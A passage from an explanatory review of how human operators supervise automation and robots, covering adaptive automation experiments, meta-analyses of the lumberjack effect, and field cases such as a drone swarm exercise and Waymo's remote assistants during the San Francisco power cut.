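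Prompting operators to choose is another compromise. In a second experiment from the Swiss project, 60 people could change the level of automation freely, were prompted to consider a change, or had to make a choice. All three arrangements reduced the harmful effects of noise, partly because people chose higher levels of automation when it was noisy, and requiring a choice had a slight advantage. This suggests that people under stress will accept more help if prompted to consider it, although they have more time to choose under steady noise than in a sudden emergency.

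People also differ in how much authority they want to give automation. In the experiment by Kidwell and colleagues, highly extraverted participants tended to choose automation that acted unless they vetoed it, while less extraverted ones preferred automation that waited for their consent. A setting that one operator finds helpful may therefore seem intrusive to another.

Each arrangement also affects who is responsible when something goes wrong. Approval appears to make the operator responsible, but someone with two seconds to approve a complicated plan can't check it properly. Under a veto, silence may mean that the operator agreed or that they never saw the proposal. With a trigger set in advance, the operator is responsible for choosing a sensible rule, and the designers for making sure the system recognises when it applies. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it may be wrong to blame someone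 for an accident just because they had full authority, if they had almost no time to use it. They also note that the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to keep their vehicles under control in all circumstances, which is hard to reconcile with a machine that takes over, even when the takeover prevents an accident.

One mission can combine several of these arrangements. In an example from Miller, an operator sends an aircraft to photograph a target. The automation needs approval to launch the aircraft, has full authority over the flight to the target, and can only recommend how to take the photograph. This lets the operator focus on the decisions that matter most to them. But they have to remember which rule applies to each task, and the experiments with mixed levels of automation suggest that people can easily lose track.

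## Can operators still take over after a failure?

The operator may suddenly have to take over if the automation fails, no matter who decides when control shifts. They have to notice the failure, which is hard if no alarm sounds, and then do by hand a job they may not have practised for some time. Fixed automation can make both steps harder. Changing the division of work during the task might help, for instance by returning some work to the operator before a failure.

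### The lumberjack effect

The 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The degree is higher when automation does more of a task or takes on later stages of it. The four stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. On a drone searching for a lost hiker, automation might point the camera, flag warm shapes in the video, recommend a closer look at one, or fly there by itself.

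The researchers expected more automation to help more while it worked and to do more harm when it failed. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, compare this to tall trees, which fall harder. ("DOA" stands for degree of automation.)

Few of the experiments reported the size of their effects, so Onnasch and colleagues compared rankings instead. For each experiment they calculated Kendall's tau, which is 1 if every increase in automation improved the result and −1 if every increase made it worse. For example, an experiment that compares three systems has three pairs. If people recover worse with the more automated system in two pairs and better in one, tau is (1 − 2) ÷ 3 = −0.33. They counted differences that were not statistically significant as ties.

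| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 | Better |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 | Worse |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | Lower |
| Workload ratings | 12 | −0.24 | Lower, but not quite significantly |

These averages support the expected trade-off, but only five of the nine experiments that measured performance after a failure found it was worse with more automation. *Stages and Levels of Automation in Support of Space Teleoperations* found one of the clearest benefits for routine work. With more automation, operators of a simulated robot arm performed better and reported less workload, but were less aware of the situation. Tau also measures how consistently performance fell, not how far, so a half-second delay and a crash count equally if both differences are significant.

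The losses appeared to grow when automation went from helping people understand a situation to choosing actions. Across six experiments that included this change, tau for performance after a failure was −0.90. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose each action themselves stay more aware of the situation, and recommend keeping operators involved in these choices wherever recovery from failure matters.

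This is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis.

### Do trained professionals have the same problem?

Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the meta-analysis's 18 experiments tested anyone other than students. More automation improved routine performance in one of these four, worsened it in another and made no difference in the other two. Three measured awareness and found no effect. Only one, with air traffic controllers, measured performance after a failure, and it found no effect either. The meta-analysis therefore provides very little evidence about how well professionals recover.

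Jamieson and Skraaning also ran their own test, with licensed crews in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant. The crews ran test procedures on a pressure relief system, either manually or with software that provided one of three degrees of automation. When a valve failed to close, the crews coped about as well with more automation as with less, and they scored better on a measure of awareness when they had more. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack effect is of little use to designers of complex systems.

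Wickens and colleagues object that the valve failed but the software didn't. The equivalent for a drone would be an engine failure while the autopilot keeps working, when a good autopilot may well help. They have several other criticisms:

- The awareness test asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were.
- The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not reveal a trade-off.
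- With eight crews in each version of the running order, it may have been too small to detect a difference.
- The operators' own ratings suggested that they felt more out of the loop with more automation.

Jamieson and Skraaning answered these points in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. The objection about the valve is strong, because an experiment in which the automation never fails can't show how people cope when it does. But the objection only removes one piece of evidence against the effect, and evidence that professionals suffer from it is still missing.

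*Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) found part of the effect again, though in students. The 204 participants managed simulated air traffic for 90 minutes. For half of them, the automation highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same altitude, and the participant decided whether to act. For the other half, the automation resolved conflicts by itself. Both kinds of automation missed six of the 30 conflicts.

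People with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average to resolve conflicts that the automation missed, but they were not significantly less likely to resolve them. The delay matters more for faster vehicles. In 12 seconds, a ground robot moving at 1 metre per second covers 12 metres, while a drone flying at 25 metres per second covers 300.

*GenAI as complete cognitive automation for untrained users at population scale* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether these effects are the same with generative AI, which can take on all four stages of a task at once. Some newer playbooks, in which a language model interprets the command and writes the plan, come close to doing all four.

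### Why rare failures are hard to catch

The more reliable the automation, the less an operator gains from checking it. Suppose someone checks a drone's navigation every ten minutes, and each check takes 5 seconds. If the navigation fails once every 10 hours, the operator spends 5 minutes on checks for each failure. If it fails once every 1,000 hours, they spend more than 8 hours. Someone with three other drones to run can reasonably decide to check less often, but will then take longer to notice a failure.

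People seem to behave this way. Gouraud and colleagues cite several experiments in which operators looked at the raw information less often when automation was interpreting it for them. In a separate test of sustained attention by Manly and colleagues, people detected a smaller share of signals when signals were rarer. Mosier and colleagues studied aviation incident reports to NASA in which crews seemed to have relied too much on automation, and found a probable lapse of vigilance in 77 percent of them.

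Greater reliability can still make the whole system safer, even if operators become worse at catching failures. If automation fails 100 times a year and the operator catches 90 percent of the failures, ten are missed. If it fails ten times a year and the operator catches only 50 percent, five are missed. This comparison assumes that the failures are equally serious, which may not be true if the automation has learned to handle only the easy cases.

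Experiments rarely reproduce such conditions. In the one by Griffiths and colleagues, a failure occurred every 15 minutes on average, so participants soon learned to expect more. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, a driving study of failures without warning, explains that researchers need many repetitions to measure a response reliably, but participants become practised at dealing with the same few failures. The study therefore varied how quickly the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing.

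The first failure is the most realistic one, but each participant can experience it only once, so experiments need many participants. If 50 percent of people miss a first failure with one design and 70 percent with another, researchers need about 90 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Few studies of operators with specialist training are close to that size.

In another simulation of air traffic control, with 192 participants, the automation did fail only once. Some people had automation that resolved conflicts, some had highlighting that only drew attention to them, and others had both. The table compares each group with people who had only automatic resolution:

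| Automation available | What failed | Share who missed the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Both | Resolution only | 8 percentage points lower |
| Both | Both | 15 percentage points higher |
| Highlighting only | Highlighting | 42 percentage points higher |

When the highlighting kept working, people also noticed the failed resolution 23.6 seconds sooner. But those who had only highlighting, a lower degree of automation, did far worse when it failed. They probably relied on it to show them where to look and assumed that aircraft without a highlight were safe. A low degree of automation therefore doesn't guarantee that operators will catch a failure. A drone operator who reviews only the shapes that software has flagged may have the same problem, because nothing draws attention to the ones it missed.

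### Giving work back to the operator

Doing the task by hand now and then can keep operators attentive. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested this in a flight simulation with three 30-minute sessions. Automation monitored the engines while participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand. In earlier research, this combination of tasks had led people to miss faults.

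Everyone in one group took over the engine task for ten minutes in the middle of the second session, then returned it to the automation. In another group, only people who had been monitoring poorly took it over at that point. Both arrangements improved how well people monitored the automation.

This is encouraging because the intervention was so small. People who took over the engine task did so for only 10 of the 90 minutes. The fixed schedule also worked without measuring the operator, which makes it easy to adopt. Someone supervising survey drones could plan one drone's route by hand during a quiet part of each shift. But the experiment showed better monitoring only over a single set of sessions, and operators who work with the same automation every day might need reminders much more often. Timing also matters, because ten minutes of extra work could overload someone whose other robots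 need help.

Another experiment, by Kaber and Endsley in 2004, alternated between manual and automated control of a demanding task. According to *Teaming with Technology*, a 2025 meta-analysis by Jessica Johnson of Old Dominion University, performance on that task depended mostly on how much the automation did, but alternating improved performance on a second, monitoring task. This suggests that periods of automation freed some attention, but it doesn't show that operators became better at taking over. In the earlier meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, the same experiment showed no relationship between the degree of automation and performance after a failure.

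### Lowering automation when vigilance falls

A system could return work to operators when they stop paying attention, instead of on a schedule. *Brain–Computer Interface-Based Adaptive Automation* (Di Flumeri, De Crescenzio and colleagues, 2019) describes one built for 14 professional controllers. The system estimated vigilance from brain waves. Every five minutes, it lowered the automation if the controller had mostly been inattentive, or raised it again if they had been alert. This is nearly the reverse of how systems that relieve overload work.

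To calibrate the system, each controller watched highly automated traffic for 15 minutes. The researchers asked two questions about the traffic early on to keep the controller alert. They trained the system to treat the first five minutes as high vigilance and the last five as low vigilance. With high automation, software resolved conflicts by itself. With low automation, controllers had to resolve conflicts and accept incoming aircraft by hand. They also managed a larger area and answered questions about the traffic, and the display highlighted any aircraft they had not looked at for some time.

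Each controller then worked for 45 minutes with automation that stayed high and 45 minutes with automation that adapted, in random order:

| | High automation throughout | Adaptive automation |
|---|---|---|
| Average vigilance score, from 0 to 1 | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Share of time with low vigilance | 60% | 39% |
| Fall in vigilance from the first to the last five minutes | 49.9% | 21.4% |
| NASA-TLX score | 38 | 43 |

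The differences in average vigilance and in time with low vigilance were significant, but the small rise in workload was not. The researchers did not test whether the fall in vigilance over time was significant. Controllers also looked at new aircraft sooner with the adaptive system, though this may be partly because the display pointed out the ones they had missed.

The experiment doesn't show that controllers would have handled a failure better. The abstract mentions supporting performance data, but Di Flumeri and colleagues later explain that they could not measure performance because controllers had nothing to do while the automation was in charge. As in the experiment by Aricò and colleagues, the brain signals that triggered the changes were also the main measure of success, and extra manual work alone could raise the score. The experiment also had no comparison with changes at random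 times, so a fixed schedule like the one in the flight simulation might have worked just as well. Four of the ten authors worked for the company BrainSigns, and the team had patented the classifier.

A system also has to identify why an operator has become inattentive. Griffiths and colleagues asked participants every three minutes to rate their workload and fatigue. When participants rated their workload one point higher than usual on a ten-point scale, their odds of resolving a conflict that the automation had missed fell by a factor of 1.75. For fatigue, the factor was 1.40. If someone normally resolves 80 percent of such conflicts (odds of 4 to 1), a one-point rise in workload would lower that rate to about 70 percent.

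More work may therefore help a bored operator but make things worse for a tired or overloaded one. A tired operator may need a break or help from a colleague instead. An EEG score alone may not distinguish boredom from fatigue, because the brain activity that indicates low vigilance also increases with drowsiness.

The self-ratings are not yet a reliable trigger either. In an earlier study by the same group, workload did not predict how well people took over, and people who trusted the automation more than usual responded more slowly. In the new study, however, higher trust was associated with resolving more of the missed conflicts. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that this trust may have reflected a better understanding of when the automation was likely to fail.

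### How large is the average benefit?

Johnson's meta-analysis tries to measure the benefit of changing the division of work across many settings. It pools 35 studies from 2000 to 2025 and expresses the results as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

g = (average with adaptive automation − average without) ÷ pooled standard deviation × (1 − 3 ÷ (4N − 9))

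The last part corrects for small samples, where N is the total number of people. With 20 people, it lowers the result by about 4 percent. For outcomes where lower is better, such as workload, the sign is reversed so that a positive g always means an improvement. The pooled results were

| Outcome | Hedges' g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Task performance | 0.35 | 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | 0.30 | 0.05 to 0.55 |
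| Workload | 0.50 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

If NASA-TLX scores have a standard deviation of 16 points, a g of 0.50 means a reduction of 8 points. With a modest g of 0.30, a randomly chosen person with adaptive automation would do better than a randomly chosen person without it about 58 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the automation had no benefit.

Johnson concludes that adaptive automation can reduce the harm fixed automation does to people's ability to respond to failures. The safety figure doesn't show this directly, because it combines situation awareness with noticing critical events and recovering from failures. Better awareness scores alone could make the average positive.

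Some of the studies also compared adaptive automation with fixed automation, while others compared it with manual control. Suppose operators rate their workload at 50 with manual control and at 40 with both fixed and adaptive automation. Adaptive automation seems to reduce workload by 10 points compared with manual control, but changing the level of automation has added nothing. The analysis also combines systems that change the level themselves with systems that let the operator choose it, so it can't show which works better.

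Johnson reports that triggers based on the operator's state, such as measured workload, brought the largest benefits, followed by triggers based on events. Triggers based on performance brought the smallest and least consistent benefits, which agrees with the Swiss experiment in which people whose automation responded to their performance felt more workload and anxiety. Johnson gives no figures for the ranking, and the triggers were tested in different experiments with different tasks, so the tasks may explain the differences.

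These results are hard to check. The 11-page conference paper does not list its 35 studies, and two studies it cites on workload are missing from its references. The entry for Kaber and Endsley's experiment has the title of an older paper by the same researchers. All three confidence intervals extend exactly 0.25 to either side of the estimate. Outcomes measured in different sets of studies would normally give intervals of different widths, so these are probably rough approximations. The general direction of the results is believable because it matches many individual experiments, but the exact numbers shouldn't carry much weight.

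### Do explanations help people catch errors?

Automation is transparent if its display shows what it is doing and why. *Teaming with Technology* recommends such displays for adaptive automation, so that operators don't mistake a change in the level of automation for a malfunction or assume the automation is handling a task it has left to them. The paper also cites 2024 research by Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, who found that transparency made people's use of automation more accurate, while information about the automation's confidence did not.

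People can use automated advice more accurately without catching more of its errors. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* distinguishes disuse, which is rejecting correct advice, from misuse, which is accepting incorrect advice. Suppose a system gives an operator 90 correct recommendations and 10 wrong ones. Without explanations, the operator accepts 85 of the correct ones and rejects 5 of the wrong ones, so they are right 90 percent of the time. With explanations, they accept 89 of the correct ones, which raises their accuracy to 94 percent, but they still reject only 5 of the wrong ones.

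Explanations also take time to read. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025) had 24 US Army aviators do simulated flight tasks while software estimated their workload and used the estimate to decide when automation should help. Across four sessions, the displays either showed or hid the automation's state and reasons, and the aviators either chose whether to accept its help or had to accept it.

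Transparent displays raised aviators' workload, although the researchers had expected them to lower it. Aviators also monitored the systems less well with these displays, and understood and anticipated the situation less well than with displays that explained less. Voluntary handovers had a clearer benefit, as they helped aviators keep a better understanding of the situation when control changed and rely on the automation more appropriately. The best combination was a simple display with voluntary handovers, and the worst was a transparent display with forced ones.

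Vogl and colleagues therefore recommend simple displays by default, with explanations on demand or only in certain phases of a flight. This makes sense for busy operators, but the experiment focused on workload, awareness and trust rather than on whether aviators caught the automation's mistakes. An operator who has no reason to suspect a mistake may never ask for an explanation.

The kind of explanation probably also matters. If a drone reports that it has found a missing hiker, a thermal image lets the operator check the claim, while a sentence about how the software reached its conclusion may only make the claim more convincing. When the highlighting in the experiment with 192 people was correct, it similarly gave operators a separate way to notice that the automation had not resolved a conflict. Such a backup helps most if it uses different sensors or software from the automation, so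 that one fault doesn't disable both.

### Does occasional practice preserve skill?

To take over after a failure, an operator must notice it and still be able to do the job. Someone who has let a robot park itself for a year may see at once that it is about to hit a wall, but steer it badly.

Adaptive automation might prevent this by giving operators regular practice. *Triggering adaptive automation in naval command and control* says that studies have shown it maintains skills. The studies it cites for the benefits of adaptive automation include a flight simulation by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy and an experiment by Kaber and Endsley. But the flight simulation had only three half-hour sessions, which is too short to show whether a skill survives months of little use.

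Johnson found no study that measured skill over the long term. Only two studies tested whether people could still do the task manually after working with adaptive automation. One found no significant difference from people who had used fixed automation. The other found a slight decline in manual performance, perhaps because the automation had done the most important parts of the task and participants had practised them less.

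This suggests that practice should include the difficult parts of a job. A system that relieves operators whenever they are overloaded tends to take over at the hardest moments and return control when the work is easy. An operator might drive a ground robot for an hour a day and still never practise freeing it from rubble. Operators who choose when to practise may also choose the easy parts, and a real mission may be a bad time to practise the hard ones. Simulating failures during quiet periods would avoid both problems and remind operators that the automation can fail.

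## What has happened outside the laboratory?

Field trials and commercial services expose operators to real weather, failing radio links and other people's traffic. But they usually have no comparison group, and the people reporting the results often built or own the system.

### Seventeen vehicles at Jervis Bay

In November 2018, defence scientists from Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States tested a successor to the IMPACT control station at an Australian naval base. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports that a single operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles. The six real ones included aircraft, ground vehicles and boats.

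In six live trials, an operator who had experience with the station countered smugglers, protected a unit or defended a base. Seven experts watched and rated the system. In seven simulated trials of an hour each, the experts operated the system themselves and dealt with 35 tasks.

On average, operators completed more than 92 percent of the mission. They answered their commander's questions in 69 seconds, with over 95 percent accuracy, and took about 100 seconds to respond to an intruder. The experts rated awareness as high. Workload was acceptable, although operators dropped some lower-value tasks.

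These results are hard to judge because Pongracic and colleagues report no comparison condition. All seven experts thought the station could shorten response times, which matter because an intruder in a boat moving at 10 metres per second would travel a kilometre in 100 seconds. But the results don't include the time a crew would need without the station. If completeness is a simple count, 92 percent of 35 tasks leaves about three undone, and whether that is acceptable depends on which tasks they were. The researchers listed the accuracy of weapon engagements among their measures but gave no figures for it.

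### A swarm at Fort Campbell

A larger test took place in November 2021 at a mock town on Fort Campbell, a US Army base. It was the last field exercise of OFFSET, a programme run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) describes how one of the two competing teams had a single "swarm commander" direct small drones and ground robots, some real and some simulated. Printed markers around the town stood for civilians, hostile fighters and bombs. A robot that came too close to a threat could be disabled until a "medic" revived it.

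The commander wore a virtual-reality headset showing a model of the town, and could not see the robots directly. The team's "tactics" were much like plays:

1. Before the mission, the team wrote a plan in phases, each made up of tactics such as surveying the outside of a building.
2. The commander loaded the plan and released each part with a signal.
3. Each robot planned its own route. A drone with a low battery could hand its task to another.
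4. As information came in, the commander called more tactics. They could name particular robots or just pick a building and let the software choose suitable robots nearby.

Software estimated the commander's workload every five seconds on a scale from 0 to 100, using heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. A score of 60 or more counted as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates from twelve shifts, 377 (3.1 percent) were overload. The paper gives 3.2 percent, apparently because it divided by the number of normal estimates instead of the total.

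This low average hides some very busy periods. Eight of the twelve shifts included at least one overload, and a third of all overload estimates came from a single shift, when important visitors watched for the first 35 minutes. The team wanted to keep as many robots moving as possible during the visit:

| | During the visit | After the visit |
|---|---|---|
| Workload estimates | 432 | 1,216 |
| Average workload | 54.9 | 48.9 |
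| Share in overload | 16.2% | 4.7% |

The highest workload estimate came seven minutes into the shift, when the commander was trying to find out which robots were still blocked near the launch area and whether returning robots had finished their tasks or been put out of action. The longest overload lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander worked out how many robots were still active and how many needed new batteries. The commander could launch dozens of robots with one command, but finding out what had happened to them took much more attention.

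Overload also occurred when few robots were in the air. The next day, strong winds and a failing radio network kept almost the whole swarm on the ground for the first part of a shift. The commander launched two drones as a test, but the interface did not display the tactic. The commander's workload reached the overload range during the software repair that followed. An ordinary operator probably couldn't have made such a repair, but both commanders had worked on the system since 2017.

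The workload estimates are uncertain. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers used a fixed average for visual workload, which could not rise at busy moments. One commander considered vision the largest part of the job. The noise meter failed during every shift, and random values within a realistic range replaced the missing readings. The software also sometimes reported high physical workload for someone who was hardly moving, apparently because stress raised the estimate. The true share of time in overload could therefore be higher or lower than 3 percent.

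Adams and colleagues answer the question in their title with "Yes!", and the exercise does show that one person can command about 100 robots. On the day of the visit, the commander deployed 103 different robots, including simulated ones added after the visitors had left. However, other people changed batteries, watched for safety problems and revived drones. The study also did not compare this way of commanding the swarm with another, and it measured workload, stress and fatigue but not situation awareness.

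### Remote assistants for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis rely on people who each help many vehicles. When a car's software can't determine how to proceed, it sends a request to a remote assistant. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company's assistants answer specific requests but don't watch the cars continuously or drive them, and the car's software can reject their advice.

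In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time and 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. The cars drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for each hour an assistant was on duty. The cars-per-assistant ratio is now out of date, since *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) put the fleet at around 4,000 to 4,500 cars in October.

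This ratio resembles fan-out, but the assistants have an easier job than someone supervising 43 robots, because they only deal with the cars that ask for help. Their workload depends on how often the cars ask. If a request takes 30 seconds and assistants can be busy 70 percent of the time, each assistant can answer 84 requests an hour, enough for 43 cars to ask about twice an hour each. That capacity is ample if each car asks once a day, but far too small if each asks every ten minutes.

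For *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report, US Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies how often their remote assistants step in. Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox all refused to say.

Most of the companies gave figures for network delay, though Aurora and Tesla did not. Waymo's typical one-way delay is 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. May Mobility reported 100 to 140 milliseconds on average and 500 at worst. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a limit for remote advice.

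Network delay is a poor guide to how quickly a stopped car gets help. A quarter of a second matters little when the car is likely to wait much longer for an assistant to become free, look at the scene and understand it.

### The San Francisco power cut

Waiting times became important on 20 December 2025, when a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo (2025) said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog.

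Waymo (2026) gave more detail in a filing to California's regulator. Requests began to rise far above their usual level at about 5 pm, and some cars waited at intersections for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96 percent of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic.

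*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight that day, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Most reports came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the calls, mostly on hold. A stopped Waymo car delayed one ambulance by 40 minutes.

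SFMTA says its staff were too busy to record every incident, and that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the power cut. The power cut also makes the previous Saturday a weak comparison, but the delayed ambulance and the time on hold don't depend on that comparison. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologised at a later city hearing and said the surge in requests had also slowed its answers to the hotline.

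A service with enough assistants on average can suddenly have too few. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. This keeps about seven assistants busy. If every car starts asking once every five minutes, they need 80 assistants, which is more than Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later. Fan-out has the same weakness, because robots that share software and a street network tend to need help at the same time.

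Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the event was an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. Waymo's remedies partly fit this view. The company now gets an alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. It can also mark an area as blacked out so that its cars ask for confirmation less often.

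This second measure shifts authority from the assistants to the cars when the assistants are likely to be overloaded. Its safety depends on how often an assistant would have told a car to wait, a figure that Waymo's filing doesn't include. If that was very rare, removing the confirmation step adds little risk. The measure also works only for an emergency that the company has anticipated. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* reports that a system malfunction in Wuhan, China, stopped at least 100 driverless taxis in the road.

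### When the remote person makes the mistake

A remote assistant's prompt answer can also be wrong, as the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes in its preliminary findings, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car then sent a remote assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop signs were still out. Nobody was hurt.

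All seven companies had assured Markey's office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The incident suggests that this safeguard is unreliable, at least when a car requests help because its software can't reliably interpret the scene. If the software can't tell whether the bus's signals are on, it has little basis for rejecting the assistant's answer.

The reason for the mistake is still unknown. Markey's report criticises Waymo for using overseas assistants without US driving licences, but this assistant worked in Michigan. Five human drivers at the scene also passed the bus illegally. Assistants are at a disadvantage compared with those drivers, because they join a situation already under way and have to understand it through cameras.

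Tesla also lets remote operators drive its cars at up to 10 miles per hour. In all three remote-control crashes that Electrek (2026) examined, the car got stuck, a person took over remotely and then crashed it. One operator drove up a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles per hour. By September 2026, there were five such crashes among 36 incident reports, according to UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded in the US during remote control*. The two most recent happened at about 1 mile per hour or less.

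Tesla doesn't publish the number of remote takeovers, so the rate of crashes per takeover is unknown. Remote operators also get the situations that the software couldn't handle, so even a high rate wouldn't prove that they drive worse than the software. The five crashes do show that a stuck car can still crash after a remote operator takes over, even at walking pace.

Remote staff also respond to accidents. When a Waymo car hit a pupil in Santa Monica, California, a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. This work can't wait in a queue, so a company that staffs for brief questions also needs people to handle accidents.

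### What drone pilots remember

For *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine pilots of medium and large drones. Five served in Britain's Royal Air Force and four flew for companies. Each described two occasions during highly automated flight, one when they chose to intervene and one when the system intervened or prompted them to.

| Why the pilot intervened | Events | What made the system intervene or call for help | Events |
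|---|---|---|---|
| Bad weather | 3 | Fault in the sensors for speed and altitude | 4 |
| A failure the system had not yet reported | 3 | Engine or generator failure | 2 |
| Correcting a mistaken input | 2 | Other sensor failure | 2 |
| Other air traffic | 1 | Lost communications | 1 |

In three of the nine cases in the left column, the pilot noticed a fault before the system reported it. So experiments on failures without an alarm study a problem that occurs in practice. The interviews can't show how common it is, or how often pilots miss such faults, because the researchers asked for events that had not ended in a crash.

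The pilots' main difficulty was working out what the aircraft was doing. They depended almost entirely on screens, without the engine noise and movement that a pilot on board would notice. Warnings often appeared only when a reading passed a set limit, and the displays made it hard to see a value slowly getting worse. Some displays also kept showing old data without making it clear that the data was old. Grindley and colleagues recommend showing trends and safe limits, marking outdated readings, and testing whether sound would help.

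Pilots sometimes intervened because they were unsure what the automation was doing. One said that when the automation seems to do the opposite of what you asked, "the urge is to take control until you realize what it's doing". Similar conflicts for control occurred in the mobile-robot experiments, but there the automation misinterpreted the operator's input, whereas here the pilot misunderstood the automation. Some of the drones could not be flown by hand, so pilots could not always take over.

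All the pilots worked in crews with camera operators or safety pilots. If a crew finds it hard to follow one automated aircraft, one person will probably find it harder to follow several, unless the displays improve.

### Fleets, fighters and automatic rescue

The law also limits how many aircraft one person may fly. The standard US rules for small commercial drones allow a pilot only one at a time, although the regulator can grant a waiver. Waivers allow drone light shows, in which one person may be in charge of hundreds of aircraft. A light show is like a single long play, with every route fixed in advance, so we can't infer much from its size about how many drones one person could manage if each might need a decision.

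Air forces are also working on fighters whose pilots direct uncrewed aircraft. In October 2025, an F-22 pilot over Nevada used a tablet to command an MQ-20, a jet-powered drone. The demonstration showed that the radio link and controls worked in flight. Because it was planned and involved only one drone, it couldn't show whether a pilot can direct several drones while also flying and fighting, which is harder to establish.

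Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which the US Air Force introduced on its F-16 fighters in 2014, is the clearest operational case for letting a machine take over. The system continually compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up and returns control to the pilot. The Air Force credits it with saving more than ten pilots. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn, and the system pulled the aircraft out of its dive.

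Although there is no control group, an unconscious pilot clearly could not have pulled up. There is also almost no time to decide, and Inagaki's argument for machine authority is strongest in such cases. The system acts only at the last moment, when an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already, so it rarely interferes with deliberate low flying. It is therefore a poor model for systems that step in whenever an operator seems busy, because those systems have to infer what the operator wants.

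Shared steering is also in use on the road, as lane-keeping assistance in ordinary cars. Crash records can help show whether cars with it leave their lane less often, but finding out whether drivers find it tiring to resist the motor, or pay less attention because of it, requires trials on real roads that record steering force and gaze with the assistance on and off.

### Where the field and the laboratory agree

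In both settings, demand for attention comes in bursts. Fort Campbell's commander was overloaded in about one in six estimates during the visit, compared with one in 21 afterwards. Waymo's assistants coped with the power cut for several hours before the backlog formed. Laboratory missions rarely last long enough to include such a change, and their scripts usually spread events out, so laboratory results may understate how much spare capacity a real service needs.

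Operators also respond to pressure in similar ways inside and outside the laboratory. Those at Jervis Bay dropped lower-value tasks, much as participants in the joint NASA and Air Force experiment left chat messages unanswered when they used plays. At Fort Campbell, as in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, much of the difficulty was finding out which robots needed attention.

The field evidence includes the work of people other than the operator, which experiments mostly leave out. The swarm needed a ground crew, and stopped taxis took up the time of firefighters and emergency dispatchers. Counting only the operator understates the labour these systems require.

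Operators' awareness is the least documented part of the field record. The only evidence from Jervis Bay was ratings, and nobody measured awareness at Fort Campbell. The taxi companies told Markey's office about staffing, licences and network delay, but not how often assistants step in. The published report gives no figures for assistants' workload, how long cars wait for an answer or how often the answer is wrong. Waymo treats the location and duration of individual stops as confidential, so San Francisco can't check which ones blocked emergency routes.

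More data may become public. SFMTA has asked California's regulator to make data about stops public, and Senator Edward J. Markey's office has announced a bill with reporting requirements. Even complete records of requests and stops would not show whether assistants understood a scene before they answered. Companies could test this by occasionally sending on-duty assistants a recorded request with a known answer, such as one about a stopped school bus, and publishing how often the assistants answer correctly.
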